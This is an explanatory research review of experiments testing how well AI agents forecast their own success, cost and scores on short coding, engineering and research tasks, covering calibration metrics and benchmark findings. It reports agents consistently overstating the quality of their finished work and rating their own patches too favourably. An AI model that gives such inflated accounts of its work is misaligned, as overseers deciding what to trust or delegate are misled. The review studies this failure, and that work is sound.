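# Testing AI agents' plan estimates on short tasks they can carry out

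## What plan estimates are and how short tasks can test them

A plan estimate is a prediction of the probability of success, the duration or the cost of work that nobody has done yet. AI agents can produce such estimates on request, whether the job would take ten minutes or half a year. The numbers look the same in both cases, but only the estimate for the short job can easily be checked by having the agent do the work.

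Suppose a company asks an agent to plan a new product over six months, and the agent estimates a 75% chance of success. The company can try the plan only once, and it has to decide whether to go ahead long before it sees the result. Now suppose the company asks the same agent to fix a bug in an existing program, and the agent again estimates 75%. The agent can attempt the fix, and within an hour the company can check it with tests the agent has never seen. Repeating this with a few hundred bugs given the same estimate would show how often the agent succeeds when it says 75%.

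### What the agent works on

The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out tasks with several uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files, with little or no human oversight. In the relevant experiments, the agent is usually a language model plus software that lets it read files, type commands and see the results. It works in a sandbox. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines sandboxing as restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world, for example by limiting its internet access. The sandbox is also useful for testing forecasts because researchers can reset it and start the same task again from the same point.

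A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule. Much of the evidence on agents' forecasts comes from the SWE-bench family, a group of software-repair benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each task starts from a real problem report that programmers have since resolved. The agent gets the report's text and the code as it stood before the repair, and edits the code. Two sets of hidden tests then run on the result, and the agent has to pass both. The first set failed before the programmers' own repair and passed after it, so it checks whether the problem is fixed. The second set passed both before and after that repair, so it checks whether the agent's edits broke anything that used to work. Annotators judged that 196 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take a developer less than 15 minutes and that 45 would take more than an hour.

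*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a harder set of 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases. Its reference solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. These tasks are still short for forecasting purposes, since an agent can finish one in a sandbox within minutes or a few hours and a program can score it.

### Forecast, attempt, score

The basic experiment has four steps.

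1. Researchers show the model a task and ask for the probability that it will succeed. The session ends there.
2. In a fresh session, an agent built on the same model attempts the task.
3. Hidden tests turn the attempt into a 1 or a 0.
4. After many tasks, the researchers compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

If the forecast is about time or token use (tokens are the units of text that a model processes), the third step gives a number of minutes or tokens, and the error is how far that number is from the forecast.

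Separating the forecast from the attempt takes some care. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked for forecasts and solutions in separate prompts on 1,140 small Python tasks and set the models' reasoning budget to zero. A model that can reason at length before it answers can solve a small task in its hidden reasoning, and would then be forecasting the result of work it has already done. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used larger tasks and let the forecasting agent read files, search the code and inspect past versions first. It could not run or change anything, because they expected an agent with a partial solution to anchor on it. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave their models only the task description. Forecasts made before the attempt can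 therefore rest on quite different amounts of information, so comparing the resulting numbers across experiments requires caution.

Faulty tests can make the scoring step unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of them were broken. In one, the instructions showed lines of output with a single leading space but the hidden tests required two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. Errors like this make an agent look more overconfident than it is. Tests that check too little have the opposite effect, because incomplete repairs pass. The engineers in the audit named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks and found some serious fault in 34.1%, which suggests that most of the broken tasks err towards rejecting good work. Wrongly failed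 tasks can inflate the measured difference between forecast and success by no more than their share of the set.

### What one outcome can show

An agent that gives itself a 75% chance of completing a task expects to fail one time in four. A single failure is therefore little or no evidence of a bad forecast, and it could refute only a forecast of 100%. Researchers need more outcomes, which they can get in two ways.

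Researchers can test a single forecast by repeating the task. Suvarna and colleagues ran each of their models 32 times on every task, each time in a fresh environment. On a task called token-auth-websocket, two models both forecast an 88% chance of success. The large model, GLM-5.2, solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%. The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, never solved it. Thirty-two failures in a row would be practically impossible if its chance of success were 88%, so the results show that its forecast for this task was wrong.

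It is easier to run many different tasks once each and pool the results, but this is a weaker test. If an agent gives each of 100 tasks a 75% chance of success and 75 succeed, the forecasts are right as a group, but the group may consist of 75 tasks that the agent would always solve and 25 that it never would. The pooled result doesn't show that 75% was the best available estimate for any one task, which matters to someone deciding about one particular plan.

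### Measuring the error

Take an agent that says 80% on each of ten tasks and solves five.

The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap, the mean predicted success rate minus the actual success rate. Here it is 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points.

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the tasks it puts at 70% succeed. Researchers usually report calibration as expected calibration error (ECE). They group forecasts with similar probabilities, take the distance between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and average those distances. The ten forecasts of 80% form one group with a success rate of 50%, so the ECE is 0.30, the same as the gap. The two measures can differ. An agent that greatly overestimates its chances on hard tasks and underestimates them equally on easy ones can have a gap of zero and a large ECE.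 The ECE also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) divides the probability scale into ten equal intervals, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts an equal number of forecasts in each of ten groups.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower is better. Each of the five successes contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the five failures (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which averages to 0.34. An agent that had said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The score has a property that makes it useful for training as well as for measuring, and Hathidara uses it for both. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states c, the expected Brier score is

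p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong number. It is zero only when c = p, so an agent gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the two terms are 0.25 and 0.09, which again add up to 0.34. An agent whose base rate (its share of successes over the whole set) is 22% would score 0.17 by always forecasting 22%, so 0.25 can't serve as a pass mark for every agent.

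None of these measures isolates discrimination, the agent's ability to tell the tasks it will solve from the tasks it will not. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the agent gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. An agent that gives every task the same probability, whether 80% or 50%, produces only ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

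Another agent could have the same five successes and five failures, but with estimates of 90% on the tasks it solved and 70% on the tasks it failed.

| Forecasts on ten tasks, five solved | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 50% on every task | 0 points | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the solved, 70% on the failed | 30 points | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

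The agent that always estimates 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help in choosing which task to hand over. Estimates of 90% and 70% give another agent the worst ECE of the three, even though they sort the tasks without a mistake. The Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, is the same for both agents.

The difference matters most when someone tries to correct the forecasts. Recalibration uses past forecasts and outcomes to fit a correction that maps stated probabilities to more accurate ones. For the agent that sorts perfectly, it would turn 90% into 100% and 70% into 0%, and if the pattern held on new tasks, the Brier score would drop to zero. For the agent that says 80% to everything, the best correction is to replace 80% with 50%. That closes the gap but leaves the forecasts as uninformative as before, because recalibration cannot distinguish between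 tasks to which the agent gave the same probability. Recalibration also needs outcomes to fit on, and a six-month plan has none when someone has to approve it.

Ten tasks are far too few for these tests in practice. The standard error of a success rate θ over N independent tasks is √(θ(1 − θ)/N), which shrinks slowly as N grows. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the textbook error bars built on this formula are too narrow for small benchmarks and have zero width if a model passes every task. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that is more accurate for small samples. By Wilson's formula, five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The agent that said 80% was therefore probably overconfident, but by anywhere from about 4 to 56 percentage points. With 50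 successes out of 100, the range narrows to 40–60%. Tasks from the same codebase may also tend to pass or fail together, in which case a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred unrelated ones.

Discrimination is even harder to estimate precisely. On 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, Kaddour and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.62 for forecasts by GPT-5.2-Codex, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75. The forecasts could therefore be anywhere from no better than chance to fairly useful.

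### From knowing an answer to finishing a job

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the idea of asking a model to estimate its own chances of success. They trained language models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each trivia question, they sampled thirty answers. If twenty were right, the question appeared in the training data twenty times labelled "I know" and ten times labelled "I don't know".

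The largest model was well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other kinds of question it often wasn't, though it kept some ability to sort those it would get right from those it would get wrong. The arithmetic results show that a model can sort questions well and still be poorly calibrated. After training on trivia only, the model predicted its success at arithmetic with an AUROC of 0.93 and a Brier score of 0.19. When arithmetic and two other kinds of task were added to the training, the AUROC rose to 0.99 and the Brier score fell to 0.04. The sorting was already good, so most of the improvement in the Brier score came from better-calibrated probabilities.

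Kadavath and colleagues also warned that a model might learn how hard questions are in general without learning anything about itself, a doubt that applies to all later work of this kind. They compared two models of similar ability with different training data, and each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The distinction may not matter much for planning, since a good sense of how hard the work is would serve nearly as well.

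Answering a trivia question requires no action, but fixing a bug takes a series of edits, commands and test runs. Any of these can go wrong, though the agent can still correct many of them. Kaddour and colleagues extended the 2022 idea to such tasks with P(IS), short for the probability that "I succeed". This is the probability that an agent built on model M succeeds at task t, given the information I available when someone asks. That information may be a bare description, a half-finished attempt or a complete repair awaiting review. Similarly, Hathidara argues that when an agent reports confidence at every step, the number should give the chance that the whole attempt will succeed rather than the chance that the current step is right. Several routes can lead to the goal, so there is often no single correct answer against which to judge a step.

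By October 2026, researchers were measuring how well models forecast their results before attempting a task, as well as how often they succeeded. Suvarna and colleagues tested three models' forecasts on two benchmarks of command-line tasks and found all three overconfident, by 13 to 41 points.

The definition of P(IS) applies to tasks of any length. The six-month product plan, like the bug fix, has a model, a task and a body of information, so the agent can state a number for it. However, the outcome won't be known for months. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of frontier models on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so by the time a six-month plan is finished, its result may apply to a model that few people still use.

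Suppose an agent's forecasts on bug fixes run 30 points too high. Subtracting 30 points from the 75% it gave the product plan, to get 45%, is valid only if the agent misjudges product plans in the same way and by the same amount as bug fixes. Bug fixes alone cannot establish this, no matter how many are tested. We therefore need to know what would make an error measured on short tasks informative about a plan that nobody can run.

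## Experiments on predicting success before and after a task

A correction learned on short tasks can help with a long plan only if the error in a model's estimates is fairly stable across short tasks. Since late 2025, several groups have asked models to predict their success before a task, judge their performance afterward, or both. Most of the models were overconfident, but the size of the error varied widely. Some models from autumn 2026 were overconfident on some kinds of work and underconfident on others.

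### Forecasts from a task description

Barkan and colleagues used the smallest tasks. Their 1,140 problems come from BigCodeBench, a set of programming exercises, and each requires one Python function that meets a written description. They tested Llama models from Meta, GPT models from OpenAI and Claude models from Anthropic. They told each model not to solve the problem yet and to give only its chance of success as a percentage. They also warned that failing a problem it had expected to solve would have very serious consequences. The warning encouraged caution without mentioning overconfidence, but every model still predicted a higher success rate than it achieved.

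GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models that could have solved a task in hidden reasoning before forecasting it had to answer with that reasoning switched off. Barkan and colleagues consider this a significant limitation because it removes the ability that distinguishes these models. The problem mostly goes away with larger tasks. Reasoning alone can't complete a repair that depends on reading files and running commands, so a model's estimate is still a forecast however long it reasons first.

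Most of the models did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by general ability, using an average over four benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in ability, and discrimination seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either. Even with their improvement, most of the Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more capable model is better at predicting its own success.

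In a second experiment by the same group, models could accept or decline paid tasks. Their choices closely followed the probabilities they had stated, which suggests that the percentages models give on demand are related to how they make decisions.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) has models choose between solving a query themselves and delegating it, before they write any solution and without giving a percentage. It tested six model families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, and every model kept more queries than it went on to answer correctly. Some kept nearly all of them. This fits the other results, but it is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. Suppose a model correctly estimates that it has a 60% chance on every query. If delegating is penalized and a wrong answer does little harm, the sensible choice is to keep every query. The model will then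 keep 100% of the queries and solve 60%, a gap of 40 points despite its accurate estimate. A stated probability avoids this ambiguity because it shouldn't depend on the stakes.

### Forecasts and reviews of the same repairs

Writing one function from a description involves none of the searching, editing and retrying that make up an agent's work. Kaddour and colleagues studied the same question on real software repairs, using 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-Bench Pro. Attempts ran for up to about 15 minutes. The three models they tested were among the strongest at the start of 2026. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

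For each task, separate agents built on the same model as the worker agent estimated its chance of success before and after the attempt. The first agent saw the problem report and the codebase. The second, a fresh agent, saw the same things plus the worker's patch (its set of edits), already applied to the code. Because all three agents use the same model, a change in the estimates should come from the extra information and not from a difference in ability.

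The models were not allowed to run code at either stage, though a human programmer reviewing a repair normally would. The later estimates therefore measure how well a model can judge code by reading it, and an agent allowed to write and run its own tests might do better.

All three models were far too optimistic after reading the patches. GPT estimated an average 73% chance of success, when the true rate was 35%. Gemini estimated 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude estimated 61% against 27%. The table shows the results for both stages and for a version of the review in which the prompt asked the agent to look for bugs.

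| Model and share of tasks solved | When the agent gave its estimate | Mean estimate | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the attempt | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After it | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After a search for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the attempt | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After it | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
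| | After a search for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the attempt | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After it | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After a search for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

A hundred tasks are enough to show that these models were overconfident. By Wilson's formula, 35 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 45%, and 73% is far outside that range. Faulty tests can't explain the result either. Even if 30% of the sample were broken, as OpenAI estimated for the public tasks, and every broken task had rejected a correct repair, the gaps would shrink by at most 30 points. Claude's gap after the attempt could then fall from 34 points to 4, but Gemini's would still be at least 25.

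Taken at face value, all nine sets of estimates in the table were less accurate than a constant estimate of 50%, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25. Always giving the base rate would have scored better still, at 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude.

Gemini's forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%, a somewhat different failure. Kaddour and colleagues interpret this as a reluctance to express uncertainty at all. Recalibration could remove the bias, but the forecasts would still hardly differ from task to task.

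Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. This imbalance follows more or less automatically from estimates that run too high, so it shouldn't count as a separate finding about how models judge themselves. It does matter for anyone who plans to accept work automatically when the estimate is high enough, since a threshold of 70% would let through most of the failed work.

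Consulting a second and third model would have helped very little. Before the attempts, the three models agreed on whether the chance of success was above or below 50% for 87% of tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those tasks.

To test whether the models favour their own work, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches in a small sample of 25. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches were in fact better on the full set of tasks, so part of GPT's apparent self-preference may be sound judgement. Every combination was overconfident, including the reviews of another model's work. The forecasts made before the attempt, when there was no patch to favour, were overconfident too.

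### Whether seeing the work improves the estimate

The paper's most surprising claim is that all three models were better at telling good repairs from bad ones before the attempt than when reviewing the finished patch. The AUROCs before and after the attempt were 0.62 and 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. One would expect the reviewer to do better, since it has the patch as well as all the information the earlier forecaster had.

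Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the patch acts as an anchor. When the reviewer sees plausible code, it considers whether the code looks right and pays less attention to how hard the problem was. In one of their examples, the task was to expose a new dark mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, the agent gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that the worker would need to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying browser engine, without being able to look it up. The reviewer then saw a patch that seemed to handle the new value and the different software versions sensibly, and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

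This illustrates the mechanism well, but the evidence for the general claim is weak. The 95% interval for GPT runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference when both sets of estimates cover the same tasks, but Kaddour and colleagues also report that none of the individual differences is statistically significant. Their argument rests on the earlier forecast doing better in all three models. If timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would still all come out this way one time in eight. These comparisons aren't fully independent, because the three models worked on the same tasks. Gemini's result also adds very little evidence, because its early forecasts hardly varied.

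More tasks would settle the matter. Reducing the margin of error on each AUROC from about 0.12 to 0.04, the size of GPT's difference, would take about nine times as many tasks, or some 900, which is more than the public part of SWE-Bench Pro contains.

I think the data support only the weaker conclusion that reading the patch did not make GPT or Claude a good judge of it.

The intervals for their reviews have upper ends of 0.70 and 0.67, far below the 1.0 that perfect sorting would give. Faulty tests cause some of that shortfall, because a reviewer who approves a correct repair gets no credit when a faulty test rejects it. The result is mildly encouraging for plan estimates. On these tasks, a forecast from the description was apparently about as informative as a review of the finished work, and a description is all anyone has before a six-month plan starts.

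### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

With the usual review prompt, the agent judges whether a patch is correct, which encourages it to look for reasons to approve the patch. Kaddour and colleagues also tried instructing the agent to find problems, such as unusual inputs that the patch would mishandle. The agent had to report what it found before giving a probability.

All three averages fell by 12 to 15 points, and the expected calibration error also fell. Among patches that failed, the share given an estimate of 70% or more dropped from 72% to 45%. The reviews took 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7, and cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23.

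The prompt worked as intended on a patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task was to make search results include a certain identifier, and the patch added one line to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the surrounding code and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further and found that a later function would drop the new field before it reached the user. It gave the patch 25%, and the patch failed. The prompt made little difference in the example that opens the paper, where the ordinary reviewer gave a faulty repair 92% and the bug hunter gave it 85%.

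When only a quarter or a third of patches work, an agent could improve its calibration by subtracting 15 points from every estimate, without getting any better at telling good patches from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for each kind of patch. GPT's fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the search for bugs had added no information, and a simple statistical correction of the ordinary reviews gave better calibration. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. For these two models the search seemed to uncover real faults, and their AUROC rose, though with 100 tasks neither result is statistically significant (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini).

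The bug hunt raised Claude's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, which only matched that of its forecasts before the attempt. If the anchoring explanation is right, the extra money mostly went toward undoing the effect of having seen the patch.

Combining the estimates from before and after requires no further search. Taking the lower of the two reduced the calibration error to 0.32 for GPT and 0.31 for Claude, a smaller improvement than the bug hunt gave Claude. Taking the higher one made calibration worse but produced the best AUROC for both models, at 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude. These differences are again within the noise, but they show that someone choosing which tasks to delegate may want a different rule from someone deciding how much to trust an estimate.

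### Newer models and other kinds of work

Much stronger models have appeared since these experiments. The newer models that Suvarna and colleagues tested were still overconfident, but other recent results are more mixed.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to grade their own work on ProgramBench, where an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must rebuild the program from scratch without internet access. The score is the percentage of hidden tests that the new version passes, so the agent estimates a score from 0 to 100 rather than a probability. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. Their estimates were often near 80 and had little to do with how well a particular run had gone.

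In a follow-up with newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, giving itself marks in the mid-90s for several runs that had scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores by more than 10 points. For example, it gave itself 86 on two runs that had scored 99.5 and 96.7.

Opus 5 may have guessed low because its scores were so high, rather than because it has become more modest. Its average score was 96.8%, which left little room to guess too high. An agent that says 85 whenever a job seems to have gone well will look modest on tasks it nearly always completes and overconfident on tasks it fails. Both models did badly at rebuilding the PHP programming language, scoring 7% and 14.5%, but both estimated their scores at around 70.

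Every overconfidence gap depends on how hard the tasks are. A model that gives each task a 70% chance of success is 35 points overconfident if it succeeds on 35% of them, and 20 points underconfident if it succeeds on 90%. Benchmark designers prefer hard tasks because easy ones don't show which models are better, so overconfidence gaps are likely to be larger on benchmarks than on everyday work.

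In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked AI agents to predict the success of experiments before they were run. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. For every experiment, the agent wrote down a threshold the result had to pass and the probability that it would. A separate agent then carried out the experiment with at most 45 minutes on one GPU. Half of the experiments took 12 minutes or less to implement. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3 gave probabilities that were too high on average, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low.

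The table compares their Brier scores with the score a forecaster would get by always predicting each model's pass rate. That score, in the last column, is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate.

| Model | Experiments that passed the threshold | Brier score of the agent's forecasts | Brier score from always giving the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 |
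| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 |

Five of the six beat a forecaster who knew their pass rate in advance, which none of the models in the SWE-Bench Pro experiment did. Newer models may well be better at this, but the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Here the agents set their own thresholds, some stricter than others. Astra and Sol usually required the edge of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, while the other models required only the central estimate to clear it, which helps explain why so few of Astra's and Sol's experiments passed. The agents were also predicting the results of experiments that someone else would run, so their own skill at running them mattered little. In that respect the forecasts are closer to a product plan, where much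 of the uncertainty comes from outside the planner.

Kanke also gave each set of proposals to a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the written proposals. The agent that had designed the experiments had also read the code and searched the literature, but its Brier score was only 0.006 better, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Averaging the forecasts of all six models as outside readers gave a score of 0.179, better than the 0.192 for the agents that had designed the experiments. An outsider's sense of how such experiments tend to go therefore produced forecasts about as good as those made with the designer's inside knowledge. This supports Kadavath and colleagues' doubt about how much such forecasts depend on self-knowledge.

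The errors are again all in the same direction when the work is longer and the agent judges it afterwards. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. The agents could test their work on example cases, but the final score came from hidden ones. After each run, the same model read the log and forecast the hidden score, with a range meant to contain it 80% of the time.

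All fourteen models overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average and by 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. Their predicted ranges contained the true score in only 55% of runs. The score fell below the range in 44% of runs and almost never above it. Here too, the designers had excluded tasks on which a leading model already did well, which makes low scores and large gaps between forecast and score more likely.

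Cole and colleagues traced the source of the error by also scoring each piece of work on the example cases. The agents had a fair idea of how their work performed on those cases but greatly underestimated how much worse it would do on the hidden ones. Scores on the hidden cases were 18 points lower on average, while the agents had expected a drop of only 5.5. Even agents that knew their score on the examples overestimated the hidden score by 18.5 points. On two tasks that required methods that would work on unfamiliar machines or in unfamiliar regions, the agents forecast scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33.

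Thinking about what might go wrong did not make the forecasts less inflated. The prompt asked each model to name the main risk, and in about half of the runs the model had already mentioned that the work might not hold up on new cases. The forecasts in those runs were just as inflated as the rest. The bug-hunting prompt had done somewhat better with Claude and Gemini, perhaps because it made the reviewer go back to the code and look for a specific fault.

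The forecasts were still somewhat informative. Each model had made eight attempts at every task, and picking the attempt with the highest forecast captured 41% of the improvement possible with a perfect choice. This is better evidence of discrimination than 100 bug fixes can offer, but it concerns choosing between attempts at the same task and is little help in deciding which tasks to take on.

The last two studies both tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The models' forecasts were too low for small experiments that had not yet been run and too high for long engineering jobs they had just finished. A company that had tested Opus 5.5 only on the small experiments would have learned to adjust the model's forecasts upwards, which would have made the forecasts for the engineering jobs less accurate.

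## Experiments on confidence reported during a task

A company that has approved a six-month plan can ask the agent for a new estimate two weeks into the work. The new estimate is useful only if agents judge a job more accurately after doing part of it. Researchers can test this on short tasks by asking agents several times during a run how likely they are to succeed.

### Probabilities after every tool call

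Barkan and colleagues asked agents for confidence estimates during 499 of the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and rarely needed them all. After every call, the agent received a message with the number of calls it had used, then estimated how likely it was to fix the problem with the rest. It gave one more estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told each agent that it would be graded on the accuracy of its estimates and not on its repairs, so it had no reason to exaggerate.

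The experiment covered ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. For most models, the estimates didn't improve as the agents became familiar with each task, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.

The results for discrimination were somewhat better. Four models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting than after their first tool call. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved early in the run and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, which gradually closed the gap between the two. Several of these models recovered after submitting and reviewing their work.

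Unlike in the group's tests on small Python tasks, two models from each company could reason at length here, but their estimates were no better than the other models' and sometimes worse.

Some of the late rise in confidence may come from how the estimates were averaged. When an agent submitted early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to all later steps. This keeps the same tasks in every average, so the later averages don't consist only of slow and difficult runs, but it also adds estimates from agents that had just decided they were finished.

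### Estimates from a partial log

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence moved the other way. For their 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, they gave a fresh copy of the worker's model the log of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the run's steps and asked it to estimate the chance of success.

| Model and share of tasks solved | Mean estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | AUROC at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run |
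|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Claude's calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.19 between the first and second readings, but this is weak evidence of learning, because an estimate that drops from 58% to 17% has to pass the true success rate of 27% on the way, whatever is happening in the run. Confidence fell about as much on the runs that would succeed as on those that would fail, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet", and the two group averages stayed within 5 points of each other throughout.

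Claude's confidence fell slightly more on its successes (46 points) than on its failures (38 points). With p = 0.04 for one model out of three, this could easily be chance. Gemini's higher AUROC in the second half is the only sign of improvement, and it is based on just 22 successful runs.

### Why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in the other

One likely reason is that Barkan and colleagues' agents judged their own work in the same session they did it, with all their earlier estimates in view, while Kaddour and colleagues had an outside reader make the estimates.

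Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for SWE-bench tasks and rate how correct the patches were. When a patch appeared in a new session as user-supplied text, the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the same conversation, one turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The ratings were inflated mostly for faulty patches. In a related test on insecure code, telling a model in a new session that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to come from where the code appears in the conversation rather than from a claim of authorship.

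This fits the gradual rise in the Sonnet models' confidence on failing tasks. The size of the effect may not carry over, though. Khullar and colleagues studied single patches rather than long runs, and an AUROC of 0.99 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that fresh reviewers achieved on finished patches from SWE-Bench Pro.

Those reviewers also show that an outside reader isn't always doubtful. Claude's average estimate was 17% when it read three quarters of the log and 61% when it reviewed the finished patch. The runs were the same, so the difference must come from the material and the question. The prompt for partial logs included an instruction to consider "signs of confusion", and a log of unfinished work usually contains some, such as failed commands and abandoned ideas, which don't appear in a finished patch. Barkan and colleagues' agents, by contrast, worked under instructions that described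 70 calls as more than the task strictly required.

The tasks and models differed too, and neither experiment varied these factors one at a time. To separate their effects, researchers would need to ask the agent and an outside reader the same question at the same point in the same run. Until someone does that, a rise or fall in an agent's average confidence can't be taken as a sign of how the work is going.

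### Changes of direction in research tasks

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied agents' confidence during searches for information. An agent that is searching can drop a bad idea and lose only the time spent on it. Early mistakes can have more lasting effects in software repair, where the agent changes the files it is working on and everything that follows may be affected.

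The experiments tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on three sets of questions. The first was BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and the second was its Chinese counterpart. The third was the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted every question eight times. In each attempt, the agent could search the web and read pages, using at most 80 tool calls, and it gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every call.

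At the end of a run, the agents' confidence was a good guide to whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, the AUROC was no higher than 0.60, and 90% of the way through it was still below 0.70. Measures based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words did no better, and neither did statistical models that combined five measures.

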